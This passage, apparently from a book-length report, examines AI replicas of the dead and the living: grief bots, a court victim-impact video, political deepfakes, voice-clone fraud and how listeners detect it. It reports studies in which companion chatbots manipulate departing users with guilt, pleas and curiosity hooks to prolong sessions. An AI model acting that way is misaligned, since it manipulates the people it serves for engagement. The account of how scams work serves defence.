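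Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before leaving, although they could just close the app. In three sets of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one. A farewell gives the app a clear signal that its user is about to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a character and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers did this 200 times with each app and sorted the replies into types. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at a secret or ignored the goodbye.

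PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, gave none. The reported average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. These rates come from very short conversations with a simulated user, so the rate for people who have used a companion for months could be higher or lower.

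The audit cannot show that anyone at these companies wrote the pleas or asked for them. The pleas may come from the human dialogue and fiction that language models learn from, in which characters often beg each other to stay, or from users, who create the characters on some of the apps. But a company that earns money from longer sessions has little reason to remove the pleas, though Flourish's result suggests that removing them is possible.

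De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, and participants could then leave or continue for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
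|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Protests that the user is leaving already | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you", and a plea to stay | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm, in a description | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The most effective, which promised one more thing, increased the number of messages roughly fifteenfold, but from a very low starting point:

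3.6 − 0.2 = 3.4 extra messages

98 − 16 = 82 extra seconds

Participants stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, and some because the pushier replies made them angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment was not the reason. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had written again after a manipulative reply. In 75% of these, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and in 43% they were polite about it. One answered a chatbot's pleas with "You have been more than enough."

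This fits the description of exploitation fairly well. An app that sells advertising or subscriptions would benefit from the extra minutes, but the users didn't enjoy them and most were still trying to leave. A minute and a half is a small loss, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether people would put up with it every evening.

The last column of the table suggests that customers will punish only some of these tactics. The needy and coercive replies made people want to quit, but the promise of one more thing did not, although participants recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that watched its customer ratings would learn to stop using the first two and keep the third. A replica could use it by offering a story, such as "Before you go, did I ever tell you how I met your father?" A daughter would find this harder to ignore than a stranger's remark, and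 a generative replica may invent the story.

Begging might also work better in a mother's voice than it did in the experiment. Guilt did not explain why participants stayed, but De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that it would. People mostly feel guilty toward those they are close to, and the participants had known the chatbot for 15 minutes. In another experiment, talking for 15 minutes instead of five did not change how well the promise of one more thing worked. But a daughter has known her mother for decades, so this result is weak evidence about replicas.

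### Paying, buying and confiding

A company could exploit a user's attachment to a replica by raising the price. Charging for a replica is not exploitation in itself, since making and running one costs money. But while a new customer can compare services or choose none, a year later one company may hold the cloned voice, the corrections that made it sound right and every conversation with it. No competitor can supply these, so the company could double the fee and lose few customers. Asking for the renewal in the dead person's voice would add to the pressure.

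The company can also take away something users love without raising the price. De Freitas and colleagues note that when Replika removed erotic roleplay from its app, users reported reactions resembling grief. Those users had lost features of a fictional partner. A mourner whose replica changed after an update might feel the loss of a parent again. (Whether replicas help or harm grieving people in general is a separate question.)

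Advertisers have used the dead for years, usually celebrities whose heirs gave permission. In a 2023 Volkswagen commercial in Brazil, software put the face of the singer Elis Regina, who died in 1982, on an actress, so that Regina appeared to sing a duet with her daughter, Maria Rita. Many viewers loved it, but others objected that Regina had opposed the military dictatorship and Volkswagen's Brazilian subsidiary had collaborated with it.

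Maria Rita knew what she was taking part in, and viewers knew they were watching a commercial. An advertisement inside a private conversation with a replica would be harder to recognize. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska, a Cambridge researcher, explains in Scientific American's *AI Offers Digital Immortality for Deceased Loved Ones* that a replica's words are a prediction of how the person would have reacted. A paid recommendation is not such a prediction, because the advertiser chooses it, but the user could mistake it for their grandmother's own taste in soup.

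People also tell replicas things they would not tell a company. De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people disclosed more to systems that seemed human, and a replica of a trusted relative also has that person's reputation for keeping secrets. When someone confesses a shameful thought to a chatbot, whoever stores the conversation gets it too.

Relatives could also learn what a user tells a replica. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, says in NYU's *Looking for closure, a grandson built a ghost in the machine* that a replica of one person should have different versions for different users, so that information does not leak between them. Otherwise, a brother could ask his mother's replica what his sister has said about him.

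The sister in this example would probably approve of a system that used her words to keep the conversation going, but she would be much less likely to approve if it used them to work out when she was lonely enough to buy something. The same stored conversation can serve either purpose, and she cannot see which one it is being used for.

### Three imagined services

*Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars* (Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, 2024) explores such problems through three invented companies. It uses design fiction, a method in which researchers write plausible events and make mock products to go with them (Popular Science, *AI ethicists warn of 'digital hauntings' from dead loved ones*). The scenarios show how things could go wrong, but they don't measure how often that happens.

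The first company, MaNana, lets people make a replica of their dead grandmother without her consent. Its mock advertisement in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?* promises that customers can "be the favorite grandkid forever". A woman enjoys the service until her free premium trial ends and the replica starts suggesting a food delivery company in her grandmother's manner. She feels she has disrespected her grandmother and wants to end the service with some dignity, but MaNana offers no way to do this.

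In the second scenario, a dying woman uses a company called Paren't to leave a replica of herself for her eight-year-old son. It comforts him at first. Later, as it adapts to him, it generates replies implying that they will soon meet in person.

The third company, Stay, sells a 20-year subscription to a man who tells nobody about it. After his death, his adult children start getting messages from his replica. One ignores them and receives more and more. The other talks to the replica, becomes exhausted, and feels guilty about what would happen to it if the conversations stopped. The children cannot cancel the subscription because only their father signed the contract.

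Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish between the data donor, whose material the replica imitates, the data recipient, who controls that material, and the service interactant, who talks to the replica. In the third scenario, the father was the donor and meant well, but his children were the interactants and never consented. If neither child wants the messages and Stay keeps sending them because the contract pays for it, Stay is exploiting the children.

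MaNana is the clearest case of exploitation of the three because it uses a woman's love for her grandmother to sell meals. The woman objects as soon as she notices. Paren't doesn't seem to exploit the boy, since nobody gains from his confusion. A fault in a company's software can hurt a child badly without the company exploiting the child's feelings.

Several elements of these stories now exist. In November 2025 the American company 2wai promoted its avatar app with a film in which a pregnant woman talks to her dead mother on her phone. The avatar later tells bedtime stories to the grandson and is still there when he is an adult. The product in the film resembles Paren't without the malfunction. In December 2025 Meta received a patent on using a language model to simulate a social media user who is away or dead, including by responding to other people's posts and messages. This resembles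 Stay's unrequested messages, although Meta said it had no plans to build the system. There seems to be no documented case of a private replica of a relative slipping advertisements into conversation, which is the most notorious element of the stories.

### Christopher Pelkey's statement to the judge

A replica can also appeal to the empathy of people who never knew the person. In 2021 Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, in a road rage incident in Arizona. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter, and at his sentencing on May 1, 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played the AI-generated video that O'Grady's panel later discussed.

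Wales had been thinking about her victim impact statement since the first trial in 2023, but could not find the words. She could hear her brother's voice and what he would say, though, as she told NPR in OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025), so she wrote a script for him. Her husband, who made the video, had warned her that the wrong script would be "flat and hokey", according to PetaPixel's *Slain Man's AI-Generated Avatar Delivered a First-of-its-Kind Victim Statement in Court* (2025).

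The avatar first explained that AI had recreated it from Pelkey's picture and voice. It then told Horcasitas that the two men could probably have been friends in another life, and that it believed "in forgiveness and in God who forgives". The judge, Todd Lang, replied, "I loved that AI." He added that the forgiveness felt genuine and reflected Pelkey's character as others had described it that day. Lang sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, the longest term available. The prosecution had asked for nine years and the defense for seven, as Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports.

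A message of forgiveness could lead to a longer sentence because a victim who forgives his killer is easier to like, and killing him may then seem worse. But the video was only part of what Lang heard and read. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, counts ten spoken statements and nearly 50 written ones, and the family had asked for the maximum.

On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his sentence. He had not objected to the video at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, and the judges found one. They compared the video with an earlier case's photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs had come close to being unfair but recorded a real moment, whereas the video, in the court's words, came from "the imaginings of the victim's sister".

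The state had argued that the video was reliable because Wales was close to her brother and believed he would have said these things. The video also matched a statement Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. The judges replied that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between the family's belief and the victim's own voice. They did not think the avatar's opening explanation helped, because the avatar also called itself a true representation of who Pelkey was, and they wrote that "no disclaimer could cure that error."

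The court's reasoning fits what psychologists know about source monitoring. If Wales had said "I think Chris would forgive you", Lang would have heard a sister's opinion and could have allowed for her grief. The video presented the same opinion with Pelkey's face and voice. Lang knew the video was AI, and the avatar had just said so, yet he called the forgiveness Pelkey's own. The written statement may have given him good grounds, but his remarks make it hard to tell which source he relied on. The appeal judges admitted that the record does not show exactly how the video affected the sentence.

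Wales has good answers to some of the criticism. In Gault's *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (2026), she tells 404 Media that she did intend to sway the judge, that a family has about two hours to convey 37 years of life, and that it should have every opportunity to do so. No jury saw the video. In KYMA's *Arizona Court of Appeals orders resentencing in road-rage case* (2026), she says she wanted to humanize her brother. Victim impact statements exist partly for this purpose, and a weeping relative can move a judge at least as much as a video.

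The case is therefore not a clear example of exploitation. Wales did not hide what she was doing, she gained no money from it, and Lang plainly welcomed it. But the video engaged Lang's empathy, while Horcasitas had the most to lose. When a replica moves a judge, it is not enough to ask whether the judge would endorse the experience, because the judge also has a duty to the defendant. Horcasitas's lawyer could cross-examine neither Pelkey nor the avatar. The defense also complained that the avatar was kinder and gentler than the real man, as Pereira (2025) reports in *Murder victim 'speaks' beyond the grave in AI generated video at sentencing*.

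As of October 2026, the new sentencing had no date. Gault reports that Lang will conduct it and that Wales is prepared to read the avatar's words aloud herself. With the same judge and the same script, this comes close to an experiment on the effect of the video, but an imperfect one, because Lang has seen the video and now knows that a higher court objected to it.

### The dead in political campaigns

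Politicians have used replicas to benefit from voters' affection for dead leaders. In January 2024, a replica of M. Karunanidhi, who had led the Indian state of Tamil Nadu and died in 2018, appeared on a screen at a book launch and praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, then the state's chief minister. Indonesia's former dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, had used the Golkar party to stay in power for decades. Also in January 2024, a senior member of the party posted a video in which a replica of Suharto urged people to vote for its candidates.

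These videos could work even if nobody believed that either man was alive. Supporters who loved Karunanidhi could enjoy seeing him again and transfer some of that warmth to his son. The parties could reasonably think that the dead men would have backed them, which makes the videos less deceptive than a fabricated endorsement from an opponent would be. Still, Karunanidhi could not have known how his son would govern in 2024, so the praise was really from Stalin's party, delivered in a more popular voice. Voters who thought about this might well discount the praise, but there appears to be no good evidence on how many do, or on whether either video changed any votes.

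Bereaved families have campaigned in this way too. Joaquin Oliver was 17 when a gunman killed him at his school in Parkland, Florida, in 2018. On the sixth anniversary of the shooting, his parents and other families began calling members of Congress with the cloned voices of people who had died from gun violence, to demand stricter gun laws. In August 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed an AI version of Oliver. Critics found the interview grotesque and pointed out that living survivors of school shootings were available to interview. Oliver's father, Manuel, replied that the real problem was the shooting, not the AI.

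The parents' use of their son's voice is easier to defend than Golkar's use of Suharto. They wanted to spare other families the same loss, and the members of Congress who answered knew the call was part of a campaign. But the parents had the replica express political opinions that Oliver never had the chance to develop or abandon as an adult. Someone moved by the call should treat these as his parents' opinions, which are worth hearing in their own right.

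All these campaigns told their audience that the person was dead, or could expect the audience to realize it. People who use a replica to impersonate someone living, whether to steal money or mislead voters, depend on the audience not knowing that it is a replica.

### Can a replica itself be wronged?

In the story about Stay, one of the dead man's children feels guilty about what would become of his replica if the conversations stopped. A real user could feel the same, especially if the replica generates statements about being lonely or afraid of deletion. That guilt could lead the user to waste time and money on a replica that feels nothing, but ignoring a replica that does feel something could be cruel.

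What a replica says about its feelings is very weak evidence of whether it has any. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing about feelings, so they can reproduce the usual signs of feeling whether or not they have any. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the "gaming problem" in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). A replica makes the problem worse because its purpose is to resemble someone who did have feelings. If a dying woman wrote in her letters that she was frightened, an accurate replica built from those letters should sound frightened even if it feels nothing.

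Some of these statements are false whether or not a replica can feel. For example, a replica might tell a man that it spent the whole afternoon waiting for him. But an ordinary chatbot computes only when it has a message to answer. Between conversations, there is only a stored description, a record of earlier messages and perhaps a voice file, with no running process that could wait.

It is also unclear what deleting a replica would destroy. The same language model may be running thousands of replicas at once. Deleting a replica of someone's grandmother removes its description and history but leaves the model unchanged. If anything here can feel, it might be the model or the activity during a single conversation, and neither is the simulated grandmother. Someone who keeps the replica running to spare it from death may therefore be protecting something that cannot feel.

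Philosophers disagree about how designers should deal with this uncertainty. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, argued in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010) that people should not build machines to which they would owe anything, and that treating machines as persons takes care and resources away from real people. On this view, a replica that invites concern for itself is badly designed. For example, a woman might spend her evenings reassuring her mother's replica when her living father would like a phone call.

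Others take the opposite risk more seriously. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), the philosophers Robert Long and Jeff Sebo and their colleagues argue that there is a realistic possibility of conscious AI in the near future, and that companies should start assessing their systems for it. A company could run millions of copies of a replica, so wrongly assuming that they aren't conscious could cause suffering on an enormous scale. Thomas Metzinger, who wrote the virtual reality code with Madary, called in 2021 for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so.

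Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo take a position between these in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (2025). They propose that designers should make AI systems evoke emotional reactions that fit the systems' capacities and moral status. Designers should not lead people to grieve for a system that feels nothing, or make a system that can suffer look like an ordinary appliance. Where experts are unsure, people's reactions should reflect that uncertainty.

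Replicas are an awkward case for this policy because they are meant to seem like someone with full moral status. A replica of a mother that evoked only the concern appropriate to a chatbot would be a poor replica. It helps to distinguish feeling for the person from feeling for the software. A user's love for her mother is fitting because her mother was a real person who mattered, and a replica can evoke that love without suggesting that the software is suffering. Designers could therefore keep the mother's jokes and her way of saying goodnight, but leave out claims of loneliness and pleas against deletion.

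One objection to training systems never to mention suffering is that it would hide the evidence if they did suffer. This is a serious problem for AI in general but less so for replicas, because a character's complaints reveal little about the model behind it. Researchers can study whether a model has feelings by examining it when it is not imitating a person.

A user who is still worried could archive the replica. Its description and messages take up very little storage, so she could stop using it without destroying anything. If the replica feels nothing, she loses almost nothing by keeping it, and she can reconsider if experts change their minds. The company should not charge her much for this, because a high fee would be another way to profit from her guilt.

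## What happens when a replica impersonates a living, trusted person?

Most people who talk to a deadbot know that the person it imitates is dead. The mother in Shandong did not, because her family hid her son's death from her. Victims of impersonation are similarly deceived, but the person they think they are talking to is alive and could tell them the truth. Impostors therefore have to get what they want before the victim checks with the real person.

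In their 2020 paper on realism, Slater and colleagues imagined a woman having a private talk with her partner in virtual reality while somebody else controls the partner's avatar. She might reveal secrets that she can't take back. If she never finds out about the impersonation, she will also be left with a false memory of her partner saying things he never said.

People have already used replicas of the living on the phone and in video meetings to steal money, mislead voters and ruin a reputation. There seems to be no documented case of this in virtual reality.

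### False colleagues, relatives and presidents

In early 2024, CNN reported that a finance worker in Hong Kong had received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from his company's chief financial officer. He suspected fraud, but after a video call with what looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues, he paid out about $25 million. Everyone else on the call was a replica, which he learned only when he checked with the head office. The call had seemed to settle his doubts, but it was not an independent check because the fraudsters had arranged it.

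Cases of impostors imitating relatives are harder to verify because ordinary phone calls leave no recording, so investigators often cannot tell whether a caller used a voice clone or just sobbed convincingly. ScamWatchHQ (2025), a website about scams, describes a call to Sharon Brightwell of Dover, Florida. A crying caller who sounded like her daughter said she had been in an accident and needed $15,000 immediately to avoid jail. Fraudsters made similar calls to grandparents long before voice cloning existed.

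There is better evidence about impostors who want a large audience. In January 2024, an automated call in President Biden's voice told Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) reports that the call reached an estimated tens of thousands of voters and that the man who made the audio received $150. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, was fined $6 million. A jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

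Sometimes the main victim is the person imitated. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) describes a case in which an AI-generated recording imitated a Maryland high school principal making racist and antisemitic remarks. He had to go on leave, and police protected his home because of threats against him and his family.

### What the fraud figures count

The FBI published its first count of AI-related fraud in April 2026. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses for 2025. Those losses were about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that victims reported losing to all cyber-enabled crime. According to AARP, an American organization for older people, older adults lost $352 million of the $893 million.

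Only a tiny part of this money was lost to callers using the cloned voice of a family member. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports just over $5 million in losses from these "distress scams".

$5 million ÷ $893 million = 0.6%

Romance and confidence scams with a link to AI cost victims over $19 million. AI-related business email compromise, in which fraudsters pose as executives or suppliers to get companies to pay them, cost over $30 million. That figure combines losses from AI-written emails and cloned voices. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center puts losses from all business email compromise at $3 billion, so only about 1% of those losses had a reported link to AI.

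These figures depend on what victims noticed and mentioned. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explains that the FBI counted complaints that "reported AI-related information". A grandfather who never realizes that the voice was a clone will not mention AI, and many victims do not complain to the FBI. Some who do complain may blame AI for a call that a human impersonator made. The first two problems probably matter more, so true losses are likely higher, but nobody knows by how much. The US Federal Trade Commission's figures on impostor scams cannot settle this, because they include scams with and without AI.

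Surveys can give a very different impression. DIGIT, a British technology news site, cites research by Starling Bank in which more than a quarter of UK adults, which would be roughly 14 million people, said they had been targeted by an AI voice cloning scam. Being targeted is much more common than losing money, and respondents could not easily have known whether a suspicious caller was using a clone. Almost half of UK adults had not heard of such scams.

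### Can listeners tell a clone from a person?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 Americans and played them to people who did not know the speakers. In one experiment, 304 participants heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not tell them that some clips were AI-generated.

| What participants heard | Typical share of "same person" answers |
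|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of that person | 83% |
| Real clips of two people with similar voices | 11% |

The bottom row shows that participants mistook clones for the real speaker far more often than they confused two similar people, so they were not just saying yes to everything.

Another 300 participants heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with 50% for guessing. So participants did better when they knew to look for AI. The victim of a distress scam usually doesn't know to look for it, and is closer to the participants who only had to decide who was speaking.

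Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that 50 British participants labeled clones as human almost as often as real voices (58% versus 62% of the time). When they repeated the test with 50 other people, the figures were 70% and 72%. But the researchers had removed breaths and other noises from both kinds of recording, which may have made the task harder. In Barrington and colleagues' study, the six clips that everyone classified correctly were all real and contained mouth clicks, hesitations and background noise.

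Listeners also mistake real voices for fakes. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game. Players identified 71.2% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version, but they accepted only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of genuine speech.

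Lavan and colleagues' participants labeled the same 40 real voices as human 81% of the time when they heard them alongside generic AI voices, but only 62% of the time alongside clones. Part of the drop may likewise have occurred because the better fakes in the 2026 game made the real recordings seem doubtful, even if players were no more suspicious in daily life. Still, people who hang up whenever a voice sounds odd will sometimes hang up on a relative who needs help.

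Confidence is also not much of a guide to whether a voice is real. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) asked 172 people to judge whether faces and voices were AI-generated and to rate their confidence. More confident answers tended to be more accurate for faces, but not for voices.

Few of these experiments resemble fraud. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, taxes and prizes. Its 22 participants correctly judged whether a voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But all 16 clips came from two human speakers and two AI voices, so this result could reflect peculiarities of those four voices. None of the voices imitated anyone the participants knew.

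### Voices that listeners know well

Most participants in these studies heard strangers' voices. Lavan and colleagues point out that people have detailed and robust memories of the voices of partners and friends, so a clone that fools a stranger might not fool someone who knows the speaker well. Few studies have tested this, and their results conflict.

In the oldest and most encouraging study, *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) asked 200 Americans whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. Participants rejected the fake in 50% of cases when they did not know the voice, and in 80% when it belonged to Donald Trump or Michelle Obama. Cloning has improved a great deal since then. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) tested 28 Spanish listeners, who were right 76.7% of the time about celebrities whose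 voices they knew and 73.9% of the time about the others. The difference was not significant, but a study this small could easily miss a modest benefit from familiarity.

Barnekow and colleagues used the cloned voice of a university professor their participants had met, rather than a celebrity. Participants correctly recognized the cloned voice in only 37% of cases, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026). They had five possible answers, including "no idea", so this figure should not be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

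In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) had 47 people rate recordings and clones of a friend's voice. The participants rated the clones as less trustworthy than the recordings, or about the same, whereas strangers tended to rate the clones higher. This suggests that friends may notice something odd about a clone. However, the participants were rating the voices, not trying to detect fakes, and a friend who notices something odd on the phone could attribute it to a cold or a bad line.

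The only evidence on whether a mother can tell her child's voice from a clone seems to be an anecdote. In Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI*, a journalist describes playing his family a mix of real and cloned readings of 12 paragraphs of an article. His mother thought they all sounded like him, and when she tried to pick out the fakes, she was wrong more often than right.

The closest study to a real distress scam is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025). The researchers recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends and cloned one person's voice in each pair. The other person then received a call in the cloned voice that appeared to come from the real person's phone number. The researchers found that the voice and number together were highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked. The study had few participants and no calls from an unknown number for comparison,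 so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the voice.

Another experiment by Wenger and colleagues suggests that the situation can matter more than the quality of the clone. They interviewed 14 computer science students on Zoom, supposedly about speech recognition. One of the two interviewers spoke only in synthetic clips of their own voice, and asked the students to visit a website and give personal information. All 14 complied without hesitation, including five who said they were already at least moderately familiar with that interviewer's voice. The same software had fooled few people when it cloned famous voices, but the students in the interview had no reason to wonder whether a voice was real.

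### Why frightened people don't check

Ivory and colleagues describe a theory that people assume information is genuine until something makes them suspicious. A crying child gives a parent plenty to think about other than the quality of the voice. Research reviewed by Bhatti and colleagues suggests that people under time pressure rely on quick rules instead of checking systematically, and that live calls leave them less time to reflect. (Why people respond to a loved one's voice even when they know it is artificial is a separate matter.)

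Distraction does not necessarily make people worse at telling a cloned voice from a real one. Gohsen and colleagues had 30 people judge real and cloned newsreaders while doing a simple memory task, and the task did not generally reduce their accuracy. They did better when they watched related news footage instead. A memory task does not reproduce a parent's fear for a child, but researchers could hardly justify making parents believe their children were hurt.

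Suspicion may not be enough to protect people. Bhatti and colleagues cite *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that people often comply with scam calls even after expressing suspicion. Complying despite doubts can be almost reasonable when the caller might be a relative. A father who thinks there is only a one-in-five chance that the caller is really his daughter might still pay $5,000, because abandoning her in an emergency would be far worse than losing the money.

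His mistake would be to overlook a third choice, calling her own phone, which takes a minute. Impostors try to prevent such calls by telling victims to stay on the line or keep the matter secret, or by claiming that the relative's phone is broken.

### How much does a call-back help?

Nobody knows how many distress calls are false, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the families in one town receive 1,000 calls a year from relatives who are really in distress and 20 from impostors using voice clones. Any one of these calls then has about a 2% chance of being false.

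20 ÷ 1,020 = 2%

Now suppose that all 20 impostors demand money immediately, but only 50 of the real relatives do. Then 20 of the 70 people demanding money immediately are impostors, a much larger share than in the whole group.

20 ÷ 70 = 29%

If the families judged voices as well as the players in Müller and Choong's game, they would think that 14 of the 20 impostors and 18 of the 50 real relatives sounded fake. More than half of the fake-sounding voices would therefore belong to real relatives, and about one in six of the real-sounding voices would belong to an impostor.

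14 ÷ (14 + 18) = 44% chance of fraud if the voice sounds fake

6 ÷ (6 + 32) = 16% chance of fraud if it sounds real

Calling the relative back on a known number works better. If relatives answer 80% of the time when they are safe and 60% when they are in trouble, calling back would expose 16 of the 20 frauds and confirm 30 of the 50 real emergencies. Nobody would answer in the other 24 cases, four of which are frauds.

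| What the families do | Frauds paid, out of 20 | Real relatives refused, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone | 20 | 0 |
| Pay if the voice sounds real | 6 | 18 |
| Call back, and pay if nobody answers | 4 | 0 |
| Call back, and refuse if nobody answers | 0 | 20 |

The best response to an unanswered call depends on how common fraud is. With 200 impostors instead of 20, 80% of urgent demands for money would be fraudulent, and families that paid whenever nobody answered would pay 40 impostors. They could avoid many of these payments by calling someone likely to be with the relative before sending money.

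Calling back helps even if the original call seemed to come from the right number. Fraudsters can fake the number on the screen, but someone who dials it will normally reach its real owner. The finance worker in Hong Kong could have protected himself by calling his chief financial officer on a number from the company directory. In virtual reality, the woman could take off her headset and phone her partner.

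### Passwords, warnings and better listening

After the scam calls in *You Creep! It Really Worked!*, the 14 participants saw no immediate defense except agreeing on a password with family and friends. This is only their opinion, and no study seems to have compared families with and without a password. The idea makes sense because copying a voice doesn't reveal the password. But in a real emergency, a frightened parent or child may forget to use it, so a missing password is a good reason to call back but not proof of fraud.

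The password should not appear in messages or on social media, since an impostor may have read them. Personal questions have the same weakness, so the name of a childhood dog is a poor test if the family has posted pictures of the dog.

Barrington and colleagues suggest asking open-ended questions to keep the caller talking, because their participants did better with longer and unscripted clips. But their follow-up test of clip length and scripting was inconclusive, and an impostor who can speak freely in the cloned voice could also answer open-ended questions. They also advise ignoring background noise, which did not reliably distinguish clones from real voices.

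Practice makes people only slightly better at recognizing clones. In Müller and Choong's game, players learned the correct answer after every clip. They were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, and they stopped improving after about 20. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not help listeners tell those voices from real ones.

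Software was much more accurate in Müller and Choong's study, at 94.5%. But detectors often fail on clones from systems they were not trained on, and Barrington and colleagues note that most cannot analyze a call while it is happening. Even a detector with 94.5% accuracy would cause many false alarms if families used it on every distressed call. If it was equally accurate for impostors and real relatives, it would catch about 19 of the 20 impostors in the imaginary town but also flag about 55 of the 1,000 real relatives.

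*(Blind) Users Really Do Heed Aural Telephone Scam Warnings* (2025) provides some direct evidence that people pay attention to spoken warnings. In its test, 36 legally blind and 36 sighted people received scam calls with no warning, a short spoken warning or one that explained the context. A phone company could give such a warning only if it recognized the call as suspicious, which would be difficult with a single call that seems to come from a relative's phone.

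### Borrowing the listener's own face or voice

Call-backs and passwords help only when an impostor claims to be a particular person. Long before voice cloning became cheap, researchers showed that a partial likeness could influence people without any such claim. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial Similarity between Voters and Candidates Causes Influence*, blended photographs of politicians with photographs of voters. (Jeremy Bailenson also worked on the experiment about children and whales.)

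A week before the 2004 US presidential election, researchers showed a national sample of voters pictures of George W. Bush and John Kerry, with each voter's own face blended into one of the pictures. This made no difference to strong partisans, but independents and weak partisans tended to prefer the candidate blended with their own face. In a similar test in 2006, with two candidates for governor of Florida whom most participants did not know, voters strongly preferred the one who resembled them and did not notice the blending.

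These experiments measured opinions in a survey, not votes, and there seems to be no large independent replication. But newer research on voices is consistent with their results. Jaggy, Schwan and Meyerhoff (2025), in *AI-determined similarity increases likability and trustworthiness of human voices*, found that people like and trust voices more if they resemble their own. In 2026, a researcher told Nautilus that AI voices somewhat similar to the listener's were also more persuasive. The researcher expected that using such voices might backfire if consumers learned that companies were doing it on purpose.

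Someone who hears such a voice in an advertisement has no identity to check and may not notice the resemblance. Families can do little about this, so any protection would have to come from limits on how companies and campaigns use people's faces and voices.

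## Does meeting a replica of the dead help or harm the bereaved?

Unlike an impostor's victims, most people who use a replica of a dead relative know what it is, so the main question is how it affects their grief. Many who have tried one say it comforted them, and some say it gave them closure. But no study seems to have tracked users' grief over the following months and compared it with that of similar people who had no replica. The evidence consists mostly of interviews, single sessions and a few well-known cases.

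### What would count as help or harm

The theory of continuing bonds, which became influential in the 1990s, holds that mourners can recover without detaching themselves from the dead. For much of the twentieth century, psychologists had thought that detachment was necessary. A widow may talk to her husband's photograph or ask herself what he would advise, and still adjust well to his death. *Digital Doppelgängers, Human Relationships, and Practical Identity* describes how some bereaved parents feel "like a parent and not like a parent simultaneously", and suggests that adjusting the relationship, without giving it up, may help them regain a sense of who they are.

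Continuing bonds don't help everyone. Stein (2021), in *Conjuring Up the Departed in Virtual Reality*, cites research in which these bonds made it harder to adjust to the loss, especially for people with insecure attachment styles, such as those who constantly fear abandonment. The theory therefore doesn't establish whether replicas generally help or harm the bereaved. It implies only that wanting contact with the dead is not in itself a sign of illness.

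Clinicians do recognize an illness called prolonged grief disorder. Under the American Psychiatric Association's current manual, an adult can receive the diagnosis only if the death happened at least 12 months ago. Nearly every day for the past month, the person must have felt intense yearning for the dead person or been preoccupied with thoughts or memories of them. They must also have had at least three of these eight symptoms nearly every day:

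- a feeling that part of oneself has died
- marked disbelief about the death
- avoidance of reminders that the person is dead
- intense emotional pain, such as anger, bitterness or sorrow
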